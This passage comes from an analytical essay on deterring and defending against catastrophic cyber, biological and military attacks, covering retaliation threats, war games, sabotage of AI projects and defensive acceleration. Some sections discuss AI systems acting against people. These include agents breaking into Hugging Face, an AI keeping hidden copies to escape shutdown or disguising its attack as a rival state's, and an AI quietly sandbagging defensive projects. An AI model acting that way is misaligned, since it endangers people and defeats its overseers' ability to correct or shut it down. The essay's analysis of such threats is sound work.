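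Threats to retaliate in another domain are hard to believe when the attack is small. Few governments would expect a missile strike in return for stolen emails, so attackers keep each operation below the level that might provoke one. Lindsay and Gartzke call this designing around a threat and cite Russia's attempt to influence the 2016 US election as an example. Sweijs and Zilincik add that the Obama administration struggled to find a suitable response. Lonergan concludes that great powers have failed to deter malicious hacking in general but have had more success deterring specific attacks.

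This failure matters less for a plural order than it may seem to, because an attack too small to justify a military response could not end a major power's independence. The threat of military retaliation is most believable against the kind of cyberattack that matters most here, one that shuts down a country's power grid for months.

The best-known case of bombing in response to hacking is from May 2019, when Israel bombed a building in Gaza that it said housed Hamas's cyber unit. Israel said it had already stopped the cyberattack, and the two sides were exchanging rockets and air strikes that weekend, so the building may have been just one more target. Sweijs and Zilincik thought the strike might start a trend, while Erica Borghard and Jacquelyn Schneider wrote at the time that it was not such a big deal. The strike also proves little about deterrence, since it came after the hacking and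 against an enemy that Israel was already fighting.

### Surveys and war games

Real cases are scarce, so researchers have asked people what they would do. In *Escalation Firebreaks in the Cyber, Conventional, and Nuclear Domains* (2019), Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans about cyber, conventional and nuclear attacks on the United States that did similar damage. Respondents were less willing to escalate after a cyberattack than after a conventional or nuclear attack.

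The Monkey Cage (2018), a political science blog, reported a related experiment in which 800 people recruited online chose responses to an international crisis. About 52 percent chose to de-escalate, 30 percent chose a minor diplomatic or economic escalation, and 18 percent chose to escalate with offensive action.

This restraint lowers the risk that hacking will start a war, but it also weakens deterrence. A foreign government that reads such surveys has less reason to fear that the United States would bomb it for a cyberattack. However, the surveys may understate how much the public would support retaliation after a real attack, such as one that left people without electricity for three weeks.

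Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023), in *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, studied the last of the four conditions, which is that the attacker can't first disable the means of retaliation. They ran a war game with 580 players in 115 teams, at sites including the US Naval War College and Stanford University, and in countries including Norway and Argentina. Most players were senior professionals, and about 15 percent were experts in cyber issues. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country in a dispute with an equally strong neighbor. In the first crisis, the neighbor stirred up an uprising in a border region and claimed the territory. In the second, it invaded and readied its nuclear forces.

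Schneider and colleagues randomly assigned the teams to four groups. Teams in the first group had a cyber tool that would probably stop the neighbor from launching its nuclear weapons. Teams in the second learned that the neighbor had such a tool against them. Both conditions applied to the third group, and neither applied to the fourth.

| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the first crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the second crisis |
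|---|---|---|
| Had the tool | 41% | 21% |
| Had the tool and was vulnerable to one | 38% | 11% |
| Was vulnerable only | 28% | 0% |
| Neither | 28% | 0% |

No team used nuclear weapons in the first crisis. The teams vulnerable to hacking mostly became more cautious, partly because they doubted that their weapons would work. Many scholars had predicted that a country afraid of losing its weapons to hackers would hurry to fire them. The teams with the hacking tool took more risks. Of those that had it and were not vulnerable, 45 percent used it in the first crisis and 82 percent in the second.

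Many teams gave lower-ranking officers the authority to launch nuclear weapons, or handed the decision to automated systems, so that hackers could not prevent retaliation by cutting off the leadership. One team told its officers to retaliate with nuclear weapons even for a successful cyberattack on its command system. Such measures make the threat of retaliation harder to disable but also make an accidental war more likely. Lonergan sees a similar trade-off in using AI for retaliation, which may make the threat more believable but may also lead an enemy to doubt that anyone could call it off.

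Only 9 percent of the second-crisis games, or about ten teams at most, involved nuclear use, so the differences between groups are uncertain. Schneider and colleagues also made the tool far more powerful than a real one would probably be, to see whether even an extreme case would change behavior. The results are still a reason for caution about relying on retaliation, because a country that believes it can disable its rival's weapons may stop fearing them, even if it is wrong.

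### Nuclear threats against biological and chemical weapons

A government that has given up biological weapons can't answer a biological attack in kind, so any retaliation has to come from another domain. The United States has often left open whether its response would be nuclear, a policy known as "calculated ambiguity."

The most famous example is from January 1991, just before the war to drive Iraq out of Kuwait. President George H. W. Bush warned Saddam Hussein that he and his country would "pay a terrible price" if Iraq used chemical or biological weapons. Secretary of State James Baker told Iraq that Americans would demand vengeance and had the means to exact it. Iraq had both kinds of weapons but did not use them against the coalition.

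Iraq's decision not to use chemical weapons is only limited evidence that nuclear threats deter chemical attacks. Saddam may have thought the weapons would achieve little against troops with protective suits, or feared that using them would bring the coalition's army to Baghdad. Bush's letter also warned him not to destroy Kuwait's oil fields, but Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 wells. Baker later wrote that Bush had already decided not to retaliate with nuclear weapons, so the threat was partly a bluff.

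US policy has since gone back and forth on threatening nuclear retaliation for non-nuclear attacks. In the 2010 Nuclear Posture Review, the Obama administration promised not to use nuclear weapons against countries that had none and were complying with the Non-Proliferation Treaty. It said that such a country would face a devastating conventional response if it used chemical or biological weapons, but reserved the right to revise the promise if biological weapons became more dangerous. In the 2018 review, the Trump administration said it might consider using nuclear weapons after a "significant non-nuclear strategic attack," such as one on civilians, infrastructure or nuclear command systems.

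According to Bahrami and colleagues, the Biden administration considered promising never to use nuclear weapons first, or declaring that their sole purpose was to deter nuclear attack, in its 2022 review. It rejected both of these stricter policies because rivals were developing non-nuclear weapons that could do "strategic-level damage." None of the three administrations said exactly which cyber or biological attacks would bring a nuclear response.

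### The commitment trap

In *The Commitment Trap* (2000), the political scientist Scott Sagan argued that even vague nuclear threats can put pressure on leaders to carry them out. If a president hints at nuclear retaliation to deter a chemical attack and the enemy attacks anyway, the president may feel compelled to use nuclear weapons to protect a reputation for carrying out threats.

Susan Martin replied that a country damages its reputation by failing to punish an attack, not by choosing one weapon over another. If the president answered with a massive conventional bombardment, nobody would conclude that American threats were empty.

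Researchers later tested the argument on 1,001 American adults. They read about a crisis in which North Korea attacked Okinawa with chemical weapons, killing 1,400 Japanese civilians and 650 US troops. Depending on the version, a fictional president had made no threat before the attack, a vague threat that "all military options" were on the table, or an explicit nuclear threat. He then responded with either nuclear or conventional weapons, and the participants rated his handling of the crisis.

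A president who made a vague threat and responded with conventional weapons was no less popular than one who had made no threat, but a president who broke an explicit nuclear threat lost support. After a vague threat, using nuclear weapons was less popular than not using them. Neither kind of threat made participants more eager for a nuclear response.

These results support Martin, at least for American voters. A president might still feel trapped by what allies and enemies would think, or wrongly expect voters to punish restraint. But if Martin is right, vague threats are also less credible, because a foreign government that knows a president can back out without penalty has less reason to take them seriously. Leaders can reduce the danger of the trap only by making the threat less binding, which weakens deterrence.

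### Finding out who released a pathogen

Giordano (2025), in *Bold New Bioweapons*, argues that delay and deniability make threats to retaliate for a biological attack less credible. An engineered epidemic might look natural, and the first patients might fall ill in several countries weeks after the release. Iraq, by contrast, could hardly have hidden a chemical attack on the armies facing it.

Investigating an attack can take years. Anthrax letters killed five people in the United States in 2001, and although the letters made it obvious that someone had attacked, the FBI did not publicly name its main suspect, a scientist at an army laboratory, until 2008. A scientific panel later concluded that the laboratory evidence alone could not settle where the anthrax came from.

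When it is unclear whether an outbreak was an attack, even a fairly accurate test may not justify retaliation. Suppose that of 20 suspicious outbreaks in a century, one is an attack and 19 are natural. Investigators correctly recognize an attack 90 percent of the time, but mistake a natural outbreak for an attack 10 percent of the time. On average, they would raise 0.9 correct alarms and 1.9 false ones. If the government retaliated after every alarm, it would be wrong about two times in three. A sensible government would wait for more evidence, and an attacker might count on that delay.

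Giordano wants governments to improve their chances of identifying an attacker by monitoring orders for synthetic genes and developing better methods of tracing pathogens. He also proposes that designers of AI-generated genetic sequences embed a secure code in each one, showing where it came from and who approved it, and enter it in a global register. An attacker could leave out the code, so the scheme might be more useful for clearing innocent laboratories than for catching guilty ones.

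Much of the rest of his plan is denial. He recommends rapid tests and widely distributed factories that can make treatments, and argues that enemies are less likely to use a biological weapon if they expect the victim to limit its effects quickly. Denial would help even if nobody found out who was responsible for an attack.

AI might help investigators or the people trying to deceive them, and it is too early to tell which effect will be larger. After holding five workshops, Hersman, Blackwelder and Parachini (2026) concluded in *AI Implications for Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Defense Policy and Programs* that AI could improve detection and crisis response, but could also help states and other groups develop more dangerous weapons. They listed research priorities instead of proposing a settled policy.

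Threats of retaliation may still restrain states, because governments have much to lose. Suppose leaders value their regime's survival at $1 trillion and would lose it in a war of retaliation. Even with a 5 percent chance of being identified and a 50 percent chance that the victim would then retaliate, their expected loss is $25 billion, which outweighs a gain of $10 billion. Fear that the epidemic would spread to their own country deters them further, so a deliberate pandemic is a poor choice for almost any government that wants to survive.

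### Groups and AI systems

Retaliation has the least effect on attackers who have no territory and don't expect to live, though Lindsay and Gartzke doubt that terrorists are as hard to deter as people assume. They argue that successful military action against terrorists should discourage others, so part of the problem may be uncertainty about how much such action harms a terrorist group.

Governments can also threaten a group's hosts. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States overthrew the Taliban government that had sheltered al-Qaeda, which gave other governments a reason to refuse to shelter such groups. But a biologist working alone may not need a host, and the threat of retaliation won't deter a cult that wants the world to end.

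An AI system acting without authorization is harder still to assess. Investigators may be able to trace an attack to a particular company's model, as happened when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Punishing the company would give other developers a reason to be careful, but it might not deter the system. Threatening to shut the system down might deter it if it needed to keep running to achieve its aims, but might not if it had hidden copies of itself or expected people to shut it down anyway. If it expected to be shut down anyway, the threat would give it a reason to attack sooner.

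An AI system or a small group might also disguise its attack as the work of a rival state. A government that had promised to retaliate could then start a war against a country that had done nothing. A promise to retaliate harder and faster would be more useful to an attacker who wanted such a war.

### Threatening to sabotage an AI project

Hendrycks and colleagues propose a threat that would apply earlier, to states that might build a dangerous AI system. They worry about superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all intellectual tasks. The first state to build it might be able to dominate all the others, and if that state lost control of it, everyone would be in danger. Rivals would therefore have a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded, and a state that expected sabotage would have less reason to try building superintelligence.

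They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after nuclear mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes the leading powers' situation. Its purpose is to keep any one state from gaining a monopoly on power, so it is relevant to whether a plural order can last.

The threat has several steps. A rival would first spy on the project, then secretly damage it, for example by corrupting its training data or making its chips fail. If that didn't work, it could openly attack the computers that control a data center's cooling or the power plant that supplies it. It would then bomb the data center and, as a last resort, threaten things unrelated to AI. Most of these steps would make the project fail, so the proposal is mainly denial and only partly punishment.

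Hendrycks and colleagues argue that a data center's owner could not protect it from attack. A data center above ground is vulnerable to missiles. An underground one could take three to five times as long to build and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and it would still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal employees. They recommend that states agree not to fortify their data centers, as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1972 to limit missile defenses. They also recommend that states build data centers far from cities, announce in advance how they would respond to specific actions, and allow inspections so that nobody attacks a center that only runs ordinary services.

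The political scientist Peter Schram has modeled what he calls hassling, or low-level military operations that weaken a rising rival. According to a summary by cPASS, a research center at the University of California San Diego, he finds that hassling can prevent a larger war, even though it can also start one by mistake, because a state that can slow its rival's rise has less need to attack before it is too late. Covert sabotage of an AI project might prevent war in the same way.

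Lonergan mainly objects that nobody knows exactly what the threat should forbid. States can't describe a future superintelligence precisely or name reliable signs that a rival is about to build one. There may be no single moment when a project becomes dangerous, and a state that builds a very capable system still has to work out how its armed forces can use it. Governments may also accept the risk of sabotage if they believe superintelligence would bring an enormous advantage. She grants that threatening the power supplies, data centers and chips that AI depends on could affect a rival's calculations.

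A country retaliates for a nuclear attack after it has happened, when there is little doubt about it. But it would have to sabotage another state's AI project before the project succeeded, on the basis of incomplete intelligence. It might act too early and start a war over an ordinary data center, or wait so long that the other state already had an AI system that could defend itself.

Sabotage may also cause only a short delay. Slayton estimated that Stuxnet, which Hendrycks and colleagues use as a model, delayed Iran's nuclear program by less than three months. An AI developer can keep copies of its work in several places, and one surviving copy may be enough to continue, just as one hidden submarine may be enough to retaliate. Saboteurs could cause a longer delay by targeting the chips, which are harder to replace than data.

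Hendrycks and colleagues accept that the arrangement works only if rational actors alone control dangerous AI, and they want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and outlaw states. They also expect the standoff to be temporary, giving states time to agree on how to check one another's projects. Their proposal therefore seems more likely to delay one state's bid for dominance than to keep power divided among states permanently. If training such a system becomes cheap enough to hide, rivals won't know what to sabotage.

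### How much danger retaliation removes

Retaliation deters conquest better than it deters other kinds of attack. A conqueror can't stay anonymous, because it has to give orders to the people it rules. It also has a government and territory that its enemies can attack. A country with a second-strike force can therefore deter conquest even by a rival with the advantage in cyber conflict, as long as the rival can't hack that force.

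How much threats of retaliation reduce the risk of destruction depends on who the attackers are. In an earlier example, the yearly chance of an attack that ends the order was 2 percent in biology and 0.1 percent each in the military and cyber domains. Suppose threats of retaliation prevent 90 percent of the biological attacks that states would otherwise make, but none of those by anyone else. The table shows the order's chance of lasting a century.

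| Share of the biological hazard that comes from states | Chance of lasting a century without threats | With threats |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 11% | 56% |
| 50% | 11% | 27% |
| 10% | 11% | 13% |

A strong army can make up for much of the weakness in biological defense if states are the main danger. But individuals' share of the danger grows if AI gives many more of them the skill to make a dangerous virus. In the last row, the order has only a 13 percent chance of lasting the century even if threats of retaliation deter every state.

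## Hardening every domain at once

The threat of retaliation does not deter attackers whom nobody can find or who have nothing to lose. A country that fears such attackers has to make their attacks fail, and it may not know which domain they will choose. Defensive acceleration is an attempt to prepare for attacks in every domain by speeding up the development of technologies that protect more than they threaten.

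The idea, often shortened to d/acc, comes from Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain. Buterin's *My techno-optimism* (2023) sorts defense into four domains. Physical defense includes missile interceptors, but Buterin thinks people underrate infrastructure that provides food and communications when supply chains fail. Biological defense means clean air, quick tests, vaccines and early warning. Cyber defense deals with attackers everyone can recognize, such as a thief who empties an online wallet. Info defense covers cases where reasonable people disagree about who is attacking whom, such as a misleading political post.

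Buterin's reasons are political as well as practical. Switzerland leaves much of its power to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum, and he thinks it can do so partly because its mountains made it hard to invade. Mountains aren't enough to produce such a system, since Afghanistan has them too. His more general point is that people who can easily protect themselves have less need of a powerful protector. Governments have less reason to confine people to their homes if vaccines arrive quickly, and the police have less reason to read everyone's messages in search of hackers if computers are secure.

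In *d/acc* (2025), Buterin argues that hardening every domain at once would avoid both catastrophe and central control. Where offense has the advantage, he expects either a disaster or a protector who takes charge and never gives up power. A government that watched everyone might catch terrorists, but it would itself be dangerous and impossible to remove. He therefore wants defenses that work without assuming that "the good guys (or good AIs) are in charge."

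He wants defenses in every domain because an AI system could take over by more than one route. It could hack people's computers, release a plague, or persuade people to trust it or to distrust one another. He matches each route to a kind of defense.

Buterin's *My response to AI 2027* (2025) applies this to a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander and others, in which an AI system kills almost everyone in 2030 with diseases that spread silently and then turn deadly. Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission by a factor of 4, instant detection of infections by a factor of 3, and stronger immune systems by a factor of 1.5, for a combined factor of 18. Each case of a disease as contagious as measles would then infect fewer than one other person, instead of about 15. These figures are guesses, and the trial of ultraviolet units in Australian nursing homes found a far smaller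 effect. Buterin's weaker claim is easier to accept. He argues that an AI system that already holds a powerful position has something to lose, so a good chance that its attack would partly fail might deter it.

His argument holds only if the AI system does not control all the local authorities that run the defenses, cannot hack them all at once, and cannot convince people that they need no defenses. Biological defense therefore depends on public opinion as well as computer networks. This is a reason to work on several domains together, even if a single weak domain would not be fatal.

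### Changing the order in which technologies arrive

Defensive acceleration grew out of an older idea. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) proposes that governments and funders reduce a particular risk by delaying technologies that increase it and bringing forward three kinds that reduce it. Defensive technologies protect against the danger, safety technologies make the dangerous technology less harmful, and substitutes do the same job with less risk. The model for this proposal is climate policy, which has sped up low-emission technologies as substitutes for coal and oil.

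Suppose a cheap way to make viruses will arrive in 2030 and a good defense in 2035. The world would be exposed for five years. If governments delayed the virus-making method by two years and brought the defense forward by three, both would arrive in 2032.

Buterin calls d/acc a rebranding of differential technology development with more emphasis on liberal and democratic values. That idea is compatible with a single authority deciding which research may go ahead, but Buterin objects to such an authority. He also emphasized acceleration more at first, but by 2025 he supported slowing down the most dangerous AI too, so the two positions are now closer.

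Sandbrink and colleagues describe their approach as only one way to generate options, which governments should then judge more broadly. It works only if people can foresee what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. The researchers find that both are sometimes possible.

### What defenders are building

The largest programs so far are in cyber defense. In April 2026 Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected organizations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so they can repair their software before attackers have an equally capable model. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups. Anthropic later expanded the project, and *Expanding Project Glasswing* estimated that a major attack on most of the partners' software could affect more than 100 million people. OpenAI has similar programs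 called Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak.

Finding security flaws has turned out to be easier than fixing them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that about 50 partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws in the first weeks, and that checking, reporting and fixing them became the bottleneck. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reports a count by Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck. By November 2, the project had found 37,966 possible flaws and listed 7,349 of them in a public register. Garrity counted 5,276 of those as real and distinct, but only 217 as fixed. Since September, the register had grown by 4,613 entries and the number of fixes by 15.

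The count may miss repairs that companies made to their own products, but it is still a poor result for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program cURL, received 45 reports from the project. Of the 34 he had examined by early November, 19 didn't describe security flaws and six described real but minor ones.

Other programs focus on fixing software flaws. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) describes Project Lightwell, a $5 billion effort by IBM and Red Hat involving 20,000 engineers, and a smaller effort by the security company Chainguard, with $50 million and 100 engineers. By October, Lightwell had fixed more than 400 previously unknown flaws in widely used Java libraries, according to Help Net Security's *Java library vulnerabilities* (2026). It also adapts each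 fix to the older versions that companies still run, so they don't have to upgrade first. IBM and Red Hat haven't said how serious the flaws were, so it is hard to tell what the spending has achieved.

In July, the US government launched Gold Eagle, a program intended to become a national clearinghouse for reports of software flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* (2026) reports that the team behind OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, now receives roughly 70 security messages a month, up from about nine. Researchers using the same AI tools often report the same flaw, and a clearinghouse could remove the duplicates.

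Programs in biology are more scattered. The stated aim of OpenAI's Rosalind Biodefense program is to advance defensive acceleration in biology. RAND's strategy of August 2026 treats public health preparedness as a form of deterrence. According to Axios, its lead author, Steph Guerra, also wants large public projects to produce the biological data that medicine needs, with the most dangerous datasets open only to legitimate scientists. *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats* (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier RAND workshop where 22 participants drew up plans for such measures and listed how each might fail.

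Philanthropists have paid for some of the equipment. Balvi, a fund that grew out of a cryptocurrency windfall in 2021, supports far-UVC research, air monitoring, cheap tests and vaccines. It requires its grantees to make their work open source, so a laboratory in India or Sri Lanka can use a design without asking permission.

### Dividing a budget

A government with a fixed budget has to decide how much to spend on each domain. Under the weakest-link rule, it funds the worst-defended domain until that domain is as safe as the next worst, then improves both together. Alternatively, it can use the weights from earlier, each of which is the yearly chance that an attack in a domain permanently ends the plural order, and spend each dollar where it most reduces the sum of those weights.

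The two rules can give quite different answers. Suppose the government has $20 billion, and the weights are 0.8 percent in biology, 0.4 percent in cyber and 0.1 percent in the military domain. Halving the danger costs $20 billion in biology, $5 billion in cyber and $10 billion in the military domain, and each further halving costs the same.

Under the weakest-link rule, the government spends all the money on biology, which brings biology level with cyber. Under the weighted rule, it starts with cyber, where the first dollar removes twice as much danger as in biology. After $5 billion, another dollar removes as much danger in either domain, so the government divides the rest between them and spends $12 billion on biology and $8 billion on cyber in total.

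| Spending | Biology | Cyber | Military | Total per year | Chance of lasting a century |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80% | 0.40% | 0.10% | 1.30% | 27% |
| Weakest-link rule | 0.40% | 0.40% | 0.10% | 0.90% | 40% |
| Weighted rule | 0.53% | 0.13% | 0.10% | 0.76% | 47% |

The rules give different answers here because biology is so much more expensive to improve. If a halving cost the same in every domain, they would give the same answer, because the most dangerous domain would also offer the largest reduction per dollar.

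The weighted rule depends on estimates that may be badly wrong, because nobody knows these numbers to within a factor of ten. If the danger from cyber were 0.04 percent instead of 0.4 percent, the $8 billion would have achieved very little. The total danger would then be 0.64 percent, compared with 0.54 percent if all the money had gone to biology.

The weakest-link rule works better than the weighted rule against attackers who can see every defense and work in any domain. Imagine a group that will attack only once, with a 40 percent chance of success in biology and 20 percent in cyber. It will choose biology, so cutting its chance in cyber to 5 percent would achieve nothing, however cheap that was. Cutting its chance in biology to 20 percent would halve its overall chance of success. But few groups have the skills to switch between domains, so the weighted rule, with an allowance for displacement,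 seems the better starting point.

Under either rule, a government should compare whole programs rather than one dollar of spending at a time, because some programs are worth little until they are finished. In the earlier outbreak example, respirators and cleaner air each slowed the disease, but only the two together stopped it. A government that bought whichever looked like better value and then ran out of money would still have an epidemic.

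### When the least careful country decides

Dividing one government's budget is easier than getting many governments to contribute. When everyone's safety depends on the least careful country, as in the earlier example of laboratory accidents, that country may be poor or have other priorities.

Chowdhury and Topolyan (2016), in *The Attack-and-Defense Group Contests*, model a group of defenders who are only as safe as the one who spends least, facing a group of attackers who need only one success. Each side's chance of winning is its share of the effective spending, as in the lottery contests described earlier. Every defender then spends the same amount, and the most that each will spend is:

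x = A × V² / (A + V)²

Here A is what success is worth to the attacker with the most to gain, and V is what a successful defense is worth to the defender who values it least. The table assumes that this attacker is the one attacking and that A is $100 million.

| Value to the least keen country | Most that each country spends | Attacker's spending | Chance that the defense holds |
|---|---|---|---|
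| $100 million | $25 million | $25 million | 50% |
| $300 million | $56 million | $19 million | 75% |
| $900 million | $81 million | $9 million | 90% |

Suppose a rich country values safety at $900 million and a poor one values it at $100 million. Both spend $25 million at most, and the defense fails half the time. If the rich country raised both countries' spending to $81 million and covered the extra $56 million itself, it would be about $250 million better off on average. Chowdhury and Topolyan don't model such subsidies, but their formula shows why a rich country might want to pay for safer laboratories abroad.

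A lack of money may not be the only obstacle. The formula gives the highest level of spending that can last, but any lower level above zero can last too, much as in Cornes and Hartley's account of shared goods. If the defenders all value safety equally, only the highest level lasts once they can agree to raise their spending together. An international agreement could therefore help even without a subsidy. It would not help much with a government that doesn't want to be safe on these terms, perhaps because it has a secret weapons program.

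In the model, only one attacker makes an effort, and the rest rely on it. Ten hostile groups would therefore be no more dangerous than one. This is the least realistic part of the model, because it assumes that the groups all want the same outcome and can see what the others are doing.

The model fits laboratory safety and DNA screening best, since a customer with bad intentions can go to the laxest supplier. It fits clean air less well, because filters in Canadian schools protect children there whatever other countries do. A new disease is still more likely to reach those children if nobody stops it abroad.

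In software, by contrast, one repair to an open-source library can protect everyone who uses it, so each user has a reason to wait for somebody else to pay. More than 90 percent of the 500 largest US companies run open-source software, TechTarget reports, yet some critical projects have only a handful of unpaid maintainers. Lightwell addresses this by charging customers and giving them repairs first. Companies outside the program have to wait for the public release, so those that can't pay stay exposed longest.

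Buterin proposes two other ways to pay. One is a method of funding public goods in which jurors answer small questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. AI models then extend their answers to thousands of other projects, so that money reaches obscure but important ones. The other is to make companies pay damages if an AI system hijacks their equipment and uses it to cause a catastrophe. A water company would then have a reason to secure its pumps even if no customer asked it to. Buterin concedes that liability would not restrain armed forces, which he considers the most likely source of a disaster.

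### Tools that help both sides

A model that finds software flaws for defenders to fix can also find them for attackers to exploit. In April 2026 the Cloud Security Alliance, a nonprofit, warned that attackers would gain more than defenders in the near term because organizations install patches too slowly, according to IT Brew's *With Project Glasswing, CSA warns IT pros to prepare* (2026). A Red Hat executive estimates that the largest US companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw.

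Restricting access to the model gives defenders time, but it also gives someone the power to decide who gets protection. Anthropic chooses the partners in Glasswing, and RAND's proposal for biological data would require an authority to decide who counts as a legitimate scientist. A government whose companies and scientists are excluded might reasonably suspect that its rivals are collecting its flaws instead of fixing them, and build its own model.

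Buterin worries more about concentrated power than about wide access to strong tools. He argues that defense becomes hopeless when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else, so he wants these tools to spread. But he does not want to speed up the most advanced AI merely because it is open source. To keep power spread among many actors, the sensible compromise is probably to restrict the most dangerous tools at first, give defenders from many countries access to them, and publish fixes as soon as people can install them.

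### Protection that arrives too late

The objection Buterin found most convincing is that the defenses may not be ready in time. If dangerous AI is three years away and cleaning the air in every building takes ten years of steady work, only 30 percent of buildings will have clean air when people need it.

In the discussion under *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky made the same point with a smaller example. Some people have developed delusions after long conversations with AI systems, and he asked why nobody had already built an AI that could talk them out of their delusions. Kokotajlo raised a more serious difficulty there. In his scenario, nobody can build a trustworthy defensive AI until 2028, and by then the leading AI system may already be working to prevent it. That system could fund many showy defensive projects and neglect the few that would hinder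 it.

Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, suggested that human experts draw up their own list of the 50 best defensive projects and compare it with the AI's. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, they would have some evidence that it was holding back. Kokotajlo doubted this would work, because people could not tell bad judgment from hostility clearly enough to agree on shutting the system down. Davidson also pointed out that installing physical equipment takes years, so a defender whose AI is six months behind may not be at much of a disadvantage. This seems right for filters and pumps but not for computer networks, which an attacker could disable in an afternoon.

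Buterin proposes to gain time by making a pause possible. Manufacturers would build large AI chips to stop working unless the chips received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them with no ties to any military. Any one of these bodies could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 percent for a year or two by withholding its signature. In the clean-air example, two extra years would raise the share of protected buildings from 30 to 50 percent.

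The three bodies would hold a lot of power, which fits poorly with Buterin's dislike of central control. He tries to limit that power by making the signatures work for every chip or for none, so that the bodies could not switch off one country's computers and leave another's running. Governments would still have to agree to install the chips, and the government in the lead would have the most to lose.

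### Rivals and institutions

Defenses can also provoke other countries. Missile shields threaten a rival's ability to retaliate, and Countryland's walls made a biological attack on it more tempting. Hardening every domain at once partly solves the second problem. If Countryland had protected its people against disease while it built the walls, Stateground would have gained little from its secret weapon. But walls and vaccines take different amounts of time to produce, and the country could be in more danger halfway through the program than at the start.

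Sharing a defense makes it less threatening. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, gives the example of the Mohists, a school of thinkers in China's Warring States period. They tried to talk rulers out of attacking their neighbors, spread knowledge of defensive warfare and helped cities under attack, hoping to make aggression impractical. But by 221 BC the state of Qin had conquered all its rivals.

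The Course Correct makes the broadest criticism. It calls the belief that safety depends mainly on speeding up defensive technology "naive defensive acceleration," and compares it to the faith in attack that helped cause the First World War. It argues that people worried about catastrophes put too much effort into technology and too little into institutions that can build alliances and investigate and deal with threats. It predicts that technology will do especially little to stop great powers from using these weapons. It still supports careful work on defense as part of the answer.

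Buterin prefers to "armor the sheep" instead of hunting the wolves, because hunting down every attacker might require a world government that watches everyone. Kokotajlo agrees that armor is better where it is possible, but points out that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, since nobody could wear body armor all day. Buterin's fear also seems overstated for ordinary policing. Police forces in many countries cooperate, and this has not led to a world government.

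Events in 2026 give some support to The Course Correct. Glasswing had an excellent tool for finding flaws, but there were too few people to check the reports and too few organizations to make and install the repairs. This is an institutional problem, but a defensive program can spend money on it, and the budget rules apply to inspectors as well as to equipment. If better laboratory inspections could halve the danger from biology for $2 billion, a government should pay for them before it spends $20 billion on filters for the same reduction.
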